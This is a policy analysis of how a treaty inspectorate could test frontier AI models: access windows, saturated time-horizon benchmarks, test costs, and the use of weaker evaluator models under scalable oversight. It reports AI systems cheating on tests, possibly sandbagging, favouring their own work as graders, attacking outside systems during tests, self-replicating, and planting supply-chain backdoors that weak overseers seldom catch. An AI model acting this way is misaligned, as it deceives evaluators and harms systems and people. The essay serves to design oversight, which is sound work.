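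The inspectorate would also need to know which models to ask for. Nuclear inspectors work from states' declarations of their sites and material, and an AI treaty would have to require similar declarations for models, including those in training. The EU's two-week notice is a possible starting point. The treaty should also set a minimum number of tokens per minute, since 30 days of access at 1 million tokens a minute would be enough for only one test.

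If developers gave notice within two weeks and access a few days later, the two-to-four-month wait in the example above could probably fall to less than one month. Some delay would remain, because a developer can't declare an ability it hasn't noticed. Treaties bind states rather than companies, so each member would also have to write the inspectors' rights into its own law, and those rights would not cover developers in countries that stayed out.

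Developers have three main objections. One is security, since every outside body with access to a model gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data through a page that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got no sensitive information, though it called both incidents near misses. This is a good argument against giving inspectors a model's weights, but a weaker one against letting them work on the developer's own premises and machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic.

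Trade secrets are harder to protect, because inspectors remember what they learn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training methods as examples of commercially sensitive information, and adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. Anthropic described its redactions of METR's November assessment as a way to avoid helping other developers. This worry would be much stronger if the inspectorate had staff from rival states. The treaty could let inspectors see everything but report only conclusions to governments. A second team could review the evidence on site to make those conclusions easier to trust.

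The third objection is lost time. An earlier draft of the American order would have given the government 90 days. Companies reportedly feared that this would delay products or stop them sharing models with allied countries' testers (The Washington Times, 2026), and the final version allows 30. If the frontier's horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90, so a developer that had to hold back a finished model for three months would lose much of its lead. But testing delays release only if it starts when the model is otherwise ready. In the example, inspectors given access when internal use began would have two months before partners received the model, enough for a 30-day test without delaying release. However, they would also learn about the model earlier, which strengthens the objection about secrets.

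### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks even the start of internal use may be too late to inspect a model. He wrote on X that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims would do damage during training or the company's own tests. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

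These cases support Hobbhahn's view of when harm happens, but they support his remedy less well. The harm came from tests of hacking ability. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had no cyber safeguards and were connected to the internet by mistake. More tests during training would create more chances for the same accident, with models that have had less safety training. Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that none solves the problem of containing something much smarter than the people trying to contain it. Inspection during training therefore makes sense only with the sort of security AISI introduced after its own incidents.

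Inspectors also couldn't run a full test on every checkpoint. They could instead use the short forecasting test of Jorgensen and colleagues, and run a full test when its result jumped. The short test needs about 2.1 billion tokens, which takes a day and a half even at 1 million tokens a minute. It is also poor at predicting unexpected abilities, so inspectors would still need full tests at fixed intervals.

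Inspectors would have to work inside the company to do this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators employee-like access, covering training as well as finished models, and committed Anthropic to it. Gyges (2026) responded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company's staff to be a real check, and that Anthropic could revoke its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A treaty could make the access irrevocable, but it would not fix the shortage of people. With teams of six at five to ten developers, an inspectorate would need 30 to 60 resident inspectors, out of the 100 to 200 staff that a treaty body of ordinary size could afford.

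Periodic visits would need fewer people. METR has argued for regularly assessing a whole company instead of testing each model at release. Company-wide assessments would also cover models that never go on sale. But if inspectors came every six months, an average of three months would pass before anyone from outside looked for a new ability, about as long as in the example where they came only shortly before release.

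## The delay between new abilities and new tests

Even inspectors who get a model on the first day of its internal use need tasks hard enough to show what it can do. If they have none, they must build them, and L_build is the time that takes. In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford University warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

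A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer shows how capable they are. If two models each solve 98 of 100 tasks, one may still be far better than the other. This caused confusion in 2026, when people compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that many of the first benchmarks they used were nearly saturated. Those scores hid how much better the April version of Mythos was at writing exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. The gap became visible only when harder benchmarks came out.

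### How timed tasks become a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, argued that ordinary benchmark scores say little about what a model can do in the real world. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The model then attempts each task six times, and the researchers fit a curve that predicts its chance of success, P, from the human time, t:

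P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^b)

H is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals H. The constant b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = H × (1/4)^(1/b)

If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours.

The curve hides very uneven results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its experts start each task without prior context, like new hires, so someone who already knew the system would probably be faster.

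To fit the curve, researchers need tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds at every task, the curve never falls within the range of the data, and a horizon of 200 hours fits about as well as one of 20 hours.

### How Britain's cyber tests ran out

AISI uses the same method on its narrow cyber tasks, usually with the stricter 80% threshold. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Then it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did much better than the trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

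It couldn't tell partly because its tasks were too short. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, which makes models look weaker than they are, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

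Six long tasks would be too few even if the models had failed some of them. Suppose that a model's true success rate on tasks of this kind is exactly 80%. The chance that it solves all six is

0.8^6 ≈ 26%

Solving all six tasks shows with 95% confidence only that a model's success rate is above about 61%, assuming the six are typical of long cyber tasks. It is therefore weak evidence that the model's 80% horizon is longer than these tasks.

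The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It had only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. The earlier trend is more certain, because AISI's estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any one model released before Mythos.

Only months before Mythos completed all the long tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on the same suite. An inspectorate that bought a suite like AISI's in late 2025 would have thought it had plenty of room to measure stronger models. AISI is now building new simulated networks and adding active defences to them.

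### METR's ceiling

METR ran into the same problem after trying to avoid it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced in January that the suite had grown from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks of eight hours or more had grown from 14 to 31. METR had also removed 15 of the original tasks and updated 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. So about 40% of a published suite had needed repair or removal within a year. METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

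The larger suite narrowed the uncertainty about the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, lowering the upper end of the range from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 came out days later, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as already nearly saturated.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard METR's test results had become to interpret. In mid-January, before starting work at METR, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March this already looked too low. METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. David Rein of METR wrote, in a comment quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks of more than eight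 hours at least some of the time, so few tasks were left to show where its ability ended.

Analytical choices also matter more as models approach the limit of what a test suite can measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed older ones less. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

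*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a replacement test suite with much longer tasks on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

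METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its suite on a new model, but six and a half months passed between its May warning and the new suite. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon of the most capable models grew by a factor of about 3.5 in that period, while METR had no reliable public measurement above 16 hours. METR has some of the world's best test-builders, and an inspectorate with less practice would probably take longer.

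The new suite also tests judgement, which software can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't mean that a model can do every kind of week-long research.

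### How far to trust the doubling times

| Who estimated it, and when | Tasks and period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software, 2019–2025 | 7 |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 |
| METR, January 2026 | Software, since 2023 | 4.3 |
| METR, January 2026 | Software, since 2024 | 2.9 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 |
| METR, November 2026, as reported by Faisal | New suite with longer tasks | 3.6 |

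All the 2026 estimates of the doubling time lie between about three and five months, but they can change with the choice of tasks. METR's old task suite gave 5.4 months for the period since 2023. The new suite gave 4.3, partly because its tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of the oldest models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data under several assumptions about the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's experts as a group were too slow or too fast by as much as individual experts differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting the experts' failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

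*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses another set of machine-learning tasks and gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to the estimates above. But its time horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

Inspectors can be fairly confident of how fast the most capable models' time horizon is growing but unsure of its current length. This matters if the inspectorate raises an alarm when the horizon reaches a certain number of hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an estimate that is off by a factor of 2.3 makes the alarm about four months early or late.

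Doubling the length of task a model can complete may not be equally hard at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take. For the models, 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier progress was therefore easier than it looked. Above half an hour the link is close to a straight line, which makes recent doublings easier to compare. Nobody yet has enough data to say whether that holds for tasks that take several weeks.

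### Biology passes the experts

In biology, the best models now outscore human experts, but the test still has room to measure further improvement. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in 2024, and the best now score up to 60% higher than the biologists, which would be about 61% of the marks.

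Models can still score higher, but it is hard to know what a higher score would mean. While models scored below the experts, officials could read a result as "not yet as good as a trained biologist". Above that level, a five-point gain is weak evidence of whether a novice could make a weapon. Models were also up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

AISI then has to rely on slower methods. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also checked selected protocols in a laboratory. In 2025, models still had room to improve on some software tests. For example, they could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to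 put them all together in the right order.

Models are also getting closer to the maximum score on tests for loss of control. On AISI's simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### What a harder test costs

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 24 hours and inspectors want 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours. They time three experts on every task:

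50 × 40 × 3 = 6,000 expert hours

Ten experts working 40 hours a week need 15 weeks to prepare the tasks. If the best model's horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows from 24 hours to about 40 in that time, so the model can already complete about half of the tasks before the inspectors have tested anything. At METR's latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 47 hours.

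Experts may also fail some tasks, and METR's method uses only successful attempts. If half of the attempts fail and take as long as the successful ones, collecting the same number of timings would take 12,000 hours, or 30 weeks. By then the horizon would have reached about 66 hours, much longer than the tasks.

If inspectors wanted the tasks to still match the frontier a year after the 15 weeks end, each task would have to take about 234 hours, or nearly six weeks of a person's time. Timing them would take about 35,000 hours, or 88 weeks for the same ten people. Hiring more people would shorten the work, and 150 experts could finish the original 6,000 hours in a single week. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, this would cost $600,000, which is small beside a budget like AISI's. It would be harder to find 150 skilled outsiders at once and to trust each of them with a secret task.

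Some test material is scarce at any price. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, known as zero-days, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1–2 million, or 10–20% of what Congress gave the US centre for a year.

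An inspectorate that held zero-days would have to choose between reporting each flaw to the software's maker and keeping it secret, a choice that a private tester can more easily avoid. The maker would fix a reported flaw, ending its use as a secret test, while an unreported flaw would leave the public exposed to anyone else who found it. Member states would probably disagree on which to do, and some would want the flaws for themselves. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would avoid the need to buy them but turn the test into an attack on real systems.

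Test answers can also leak into a model's training. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Keeping a test private doesn't fully prevent this, because inspectors send the tasks to the developer's computers each time they test a closed model. For open-weight models, METR uses only hosting companies that promise to keep no data. An inspectorate could require the same promise from developers in its agreements, but would have trouble checking from outside whether they complied.

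Inspectors could instead use some tasks only once. Testing 20 models a year with five new 40-hour tasks each would require 100 tasks. Timing three experts on each task would take 12,000 hours, about a year's full-time work for seven people, not counting the time needed to write and check the tasks.

### Doing without timed tasks

The easiest change is to estimate most human times instead of measuring them. If inspectors timed people on the same share of long tasks as METR did in January (5 of 31), 50 new tasks would need about 960 expert hours, or two and a half weeks for ten people. They would lose accuracy on tasks that take several weeks, where they most need it, because people have little practice at guessing how long such tasks take.

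Inspectors could also compare models by how much they help people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task is less likely to saturate because people can nearly always make a script a little faster. It is also quick to set up, since 20 participants would need 160 hours, against 6,000 for the timed tasks. But this was a pilot with one task, and it would show inspectors only that one model speeds people up more than another, not whether either is dangerous. They would also need new participants for each model.

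Simulated networks reduce the number of tasks inspectors need, because they can measure how far a model gets through the many steps of one long attack. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, an AISI researcher explains that, unlike single puzzles, these networks may require a model to backtrack, or to find a weakness in one part of a network and use it in another. But AISI had only two, too few to calculate time horizons, and Mythos Preview has already completed both. Both were small and had no active defences, and the model started with a foothold inside. According to Quinn in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, AISI could not say after its first tests of Mythos whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Adding defenders makes a network more realistic but also gives inspectors more to build and maintain.

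In a contest, models compete against each other, so the test gets harder as the opponents improve. Chess uses Elo ratings for this. If two players have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 76%. Public rankings of chatbots have used similar ratings since 2023, based on people's choices between two anonymous answers. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament between general-purpose models, which OpenAI's o3 won. There is much less evidence that such contests can measure dangerous abilities. In principle, one model could defend a simulated network while another attacked it, so inspectors would not have to invent a harder puzzle for each generation of models.

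Contests between models don't measure ability against a fixed standard. If attackers and defenders improve together, their ratings may hardly move while both become capable of serious harm. Contests can also fail to distinguish among the strongest models. A model that leads its opponent by 800 rating points has an expected score of 99%, so inspectors can no longer tell a very strong model from an even stronger one. They would need an opponent of similar strength, which for the best model in the world means a rival company's unreleased model. Both developers would have to let their models compete on neutral machines.

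Developers can monitor real use without a test, by looking at which tasks their own staff give to models and how often the work succeeds. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such data with METR-style horizons estimated from models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as in Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark task, and success is harder to define, so the comparison is a useful correction to claims about what models do for their owners. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a break-in has a clear goal and the attacker can try many times.

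Evaluators with access to a company's internal work can also answer questions that timed tasks can't. In a November study at Anthropic, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's AI progress, according to Newsroom America. But an inspectorate using this method might have to keep most of its best evidence secret, as METR did. Records of real use also miss abilities that nobody has tried to use, and they reveal a dangerous ability only after somebody has used it, perhaps in an attack.

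## Testing a newer model with an older one

AI agents can help inspectors build harder tests, but an inspectorate's own evaluator model, the agent that builds, runs or grades its tests, will usually be months older than the model being tested. This gap makes almost no difference to running a finished test. It matters much more when inspectors grade open-ended work, design tasks at the edge of the newest model's ability, or look for the set-up in which that model does best.

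### How old the evaluator would be

An inspectorate that wanted an evaluator nobody could withdraw would choose an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such models with older closed ones. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. On the simulated attack The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

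AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has few of them and an attack may stall because of poor planning rather than poor hacking. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

The US centre got a similar result for cyber ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber ability, but only level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview varied widely by subject. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 99.5% for Mythos Preview, and 41.7% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, compared with 80.1%. The programming result is more relevant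 because much of an evaluator's work is writing software.

Newer estimates are in the same range. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyber ability, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its estimate is a little shorter. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days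 behind.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests in 2025 | Cyber | Several | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Several | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Several | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
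| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 |

All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, not the time open models will need to match the newest closed one. After a sudden jump, the same lag in months can mean a wider gap in ability. Epoch AI found a four-month lag, equivalent to 8 points on its capabilities index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

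The model under test may also be one the public has never seen. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models between late February and late September 2026, and found the internal ones ahead by about 5 index points on average. If that index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, 5 points is two and a half to five months of progress. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes an OpenAI manager as saying that having GPT-6 Astra before its general release let the company move some plans forward by six months.

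That lead could grow if developers hold back their newest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that some staff think their companies' newest models are too dangerous to release. But Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed a rule that a model must be public for 90 days before its developer may use it to build a successor. Inspectors could then always buy access to the models that had helped to build the one they were testing.

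Without such a rule, an inspectorate using an open-weight evaluator on an unreleased model would be behind by both gaps combined, very roughly 6.5 to 12 months. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the tested model's horizon would be 2.6 to 5.9 times as long as the evaluator's. If the new model could manage 40-hour tasks, the evaluator would manage tasks of about 7 to 15 hours.

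### Running and grading

None of this matters for a test that software can run and score, because an evaluator model from 2024 could do the little work that remains.

Grading open-ended work is different, because an older grader may reject a sound solution that it cannot follow, or accept a polished one that is wrong. If the tested model's true success rate is p, the grader will report

reported rate = p × r + (1 − p) × w

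where r is the share of right answers that the grader accepts and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose the true rate is 60%. A good grader, with r at 95% and w at 5%, reports 59%. If a new model's work is harder to follow and r falls to 75% while w rises to 15%, the same grader reports 51%.

Inspectors can correct for this if experts mark a sample of the answers and work out r and w. Rearranging the formula gives

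p = (reported rate − w) ÷ (r − w)

and in the example this gives back the true 60%. The experts have to mark the new model's answers, because error rates measured on last year's model may no longer hold. Marking 200 answers at half an hour each takes 100 hours, or a little over a day for ten experts, so an old grader need not delay a result by much.

The correction becomes unreliable when the grader accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones. If it accepts 50% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the divisor is 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. The experts would then have to grade everything themselves.

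### How well weaker models judge stronger ones

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines its aim as methods that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether one model's disagreement with another's answers reveals which of them are wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a checker the same size as the answering model but from a different family did as well as a much stronger one, and the correlation between the checker's advantage in ability and its accuracy was only +0.12. On TriviaQA, in which models answer trivia questions in their own words, stronger checkers did better (a correlation of +0.63). The reported significance levels imply that each correlation rests on only about a dozen pairs of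 models. The main comparison was also between equal and stronger checkers, so it is less useful to inspectors whose checker is weaker than the model it checks.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or out-argue an opponent, then calculated how often a weaker overseer would succeed with models of intermediate strength helping in stages. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the overseer's side would succeed in 51.7% of debates, 9.4% of war games, and 13.5% of games of Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. It would find a backdoor that the stronger model had hidden in code 10.0% of the time. An ordinary Elo gap of 400 gives the weaker player an expected score of 9%, so on code the overseer would do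 hardly better than the gap alone would predict.

A few months' difference in age probably produces a gap smaller than 400 points. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges, while GPT-5.5, released almost two months earlier, solved 70.5%. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 3.7 times as high, which would be a gap of about 230 points on CAISI's scale, where a tenfold difference in odds counts as 400. CAISI's scale differs from Elo, so this is only a rough guide, but an Elo gap of 230 would give the weaker side an expected score of about 21%.

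The games are a worst case, since the stronger model is trying to win. A model that is only solving a task has no reason to confuse the grader. But AISI found attempts to cheat in every model it checked, so inspectors can't assume that the model under test won't try to confuse the grader. It might also underperform on purpose, and no method yet detects that reliably.

Inspectors can make a weak judge more useful by giving it two stronger advisers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up experiments from 2023 and 2024 with both human and AI judges. The judges did better when two models argued for opposite answers than when they heard from a single model that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the best-known of these experiments, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the judges answered questions about a story that only the debating models could read. AI judges got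 76% right after a debate and 48% without one. The judges in that experiment lacked information rather than ability, an easier problem than an inspectorate's.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes a judge weaker than both its advisers that nearly always accepts an answer they agree on. Suppose that the question is whether a solution is correct, and that each adviser is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. They agree on the right answer 81% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. If the judge settles a disagreement correctly with probability q, it is right overall in

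81% + 18% × q

of cases. A judge that tosses a coin reaches 90%, no better than one adviser alone, and a judge that is right 80% of the time reaches about 95%. If the two advisers always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the result stays at 90% however good the judge is. The advisers should therefore come from different developers, which also fits the result on MMLU.

### Designing tasks and getting the best out of a model

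An evaluator with a time horizon of ten hours can't prove that a 40-hour task is solvable by solving it. Inspectors can partly get around this by dividing the task. Suppose they build it from ten four-hour stages, and the evaluator completes each stage 90% of the time. It would finish the whole task in one attempt only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), but if inspectors start the evaluator at the beginning of each stage, a few attempts at each are enough to check all ten. The weakness of such a task is that inspectors have already chosen the stages, and choosing them may be the hardest part of a week's work.

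The evaluating model's age may not matter much yet for choosing what to test. METR's staff found that none of the test designs recent models produced were useful, so people would have to make that choice even with the newest model's help.

Elicitation depends on knowing how the tested model behaves. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. An older model might find such a prompt by trial and error, comparing the tested model's scores with different versions of the prompt. It is less likely to invent a tool that only a stronger model could use, or to recognise when the set-up caused a failure. Inspectors could save time by asking the developer for its best set-up and trying to improve on it, although a developer that wanted a low score would have a reason to withhold useful details.

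Older open-weight models do have some practical advantages. Public versions of closed models have safeguards that can stop them from writing attack code, which makes it harder to build cyber tests with them. GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's ten exploit-development tasks. An open model also can't change without the inspectorate's knowledge, so results from different years remain comparable. It can be cheaper too. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

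### Using the model under test

Using the newest model, even the one under test, to help build and grade its own tests saves less time than it might seem. Suppose a harder simulated network takes four weeks to build, including one week of human decisions and review. An older agent that does the other three weeks' work three times faster finishes the job in two weeks, and a newer one that works six times faster finishes in a week and a half. Inspectors can also start work with an older agent before the new model arrives, whereas a week and a half with the model under test uses up about a third of a 30-day access window.

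The main benefit of checking test tasks with the newest model is that it may be able to complete tasks no older model can, and one verified success shows that a task works. But inspectors can misjudge the model's success rate if they rely on its results alone to decide which tasks are sound. Suppose a suite has 100 new tasks, of which 30 are faulty and impossible to solve, and the model solves 35 of the 70 sound ones. Its true success rate is 50%, but counting every task gives 35%, and dropping every task it failed gives 100%. Inspectors need other evidence that a failed task was sound, such as a worked solution that software can replay.

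A model that writes its own test will also tend to include only the kinds of problem it can come up with. Inspectors could check for this by keeping some tasks that people wrote without the model's help and comparing its scores on those with its scores on its own tasks. With about 96 attempts on each set, the comparison would detect only differences of more than about 14 percentage points, so it would catch only a badly skewed test.

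Letting a model grade its own work is riskier. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can recognise their own writing and tend to score it higher. Deleting the record of the test between sessions doesn't solve this, because the copy that grades has the same weights as the copy that answered. A rival developer's newest model would be a better grader, and it could be nearly as capable as the model being tested. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges (70.5% against 65.6%), though it trailed in writing exploits (40.7% against 57.2%). The tested model's developer would probably object to a competitor's model reading the transcripts, unless the grader ran on a machine that neither company controlled.

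When only the tested model understands a solution well enough to explain it, inspectors can ask it to break the explanation into claims that a weaker model or ordinary software can check. The method in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accepts an answer based only on such checks, each of which has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If each check has a 30% chance of passing a false claim and the checks are independent, a false claim passes all five of five checks about 0.2% of the time (0.3^5). Checks by one weak model are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure would be higher.

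The tested model should not write the sandbox or the scoring software. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. A model that writes the inspectors' own tools would have an ideal opportunity to do this, and an older evaluator reviewing the code would have to find the backdoor. Engels and colleagues calculated that a much weaker overseer would find it one time in ten.

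## Depending on states for models and money

An inspectorate can use a model as its evaluator only if the company that makes it and that company's government allow it. The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, would have the most models to inspect and would supply the best evaluators. They would also pay a large part of the budget. Many treaty bodies adapt the UN's scale for sharing costs among its members, under which the United States owes 22% and China about 20%.

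The inspectors could therefore stay behind permanently. Suppose a host government lets its own agencies use each new model immediately but makes the inspectorate wait three months. Even if the inspectors got faster at everything else, they would still get each new model three months late. More staff and more tokens might make up some of the loss, but the money for them would have to come from the same governments. This could happen without anyone breaking a promise, if a security review takes three months and the yearly dues arrive in December.

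Even if a government withheld its models for a year, inspectors would fall at most about seven months behind, because they could use open-weight models, which trail closed ones by about three to seven months. This limit holds only as long as companies keep publishing strong open models.

### What a government can hold back

| What the government withholds | What inspectors would use instead | Cost in time |
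|---|---|---|
| The newest public model | The best open-weight model | About three to seven months |
| Models the developer has not released | The newest public model | Roughly two and a half to five months |
| Versions without safeguards | A public version that refuses some work | Extra time on any test that needs attack code |
| The right to run the model on their own machines | The company's interface | None at first, but the government can cut them off in a day |

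The third row matters mostly for cyber tests. In the last section's example, an older agent cut the time to build a simulated network from four weeks to two. If that agent refuses a third of its share because it involves writing attacks, people have to do that third, and the network takes about 2.7 weeks.

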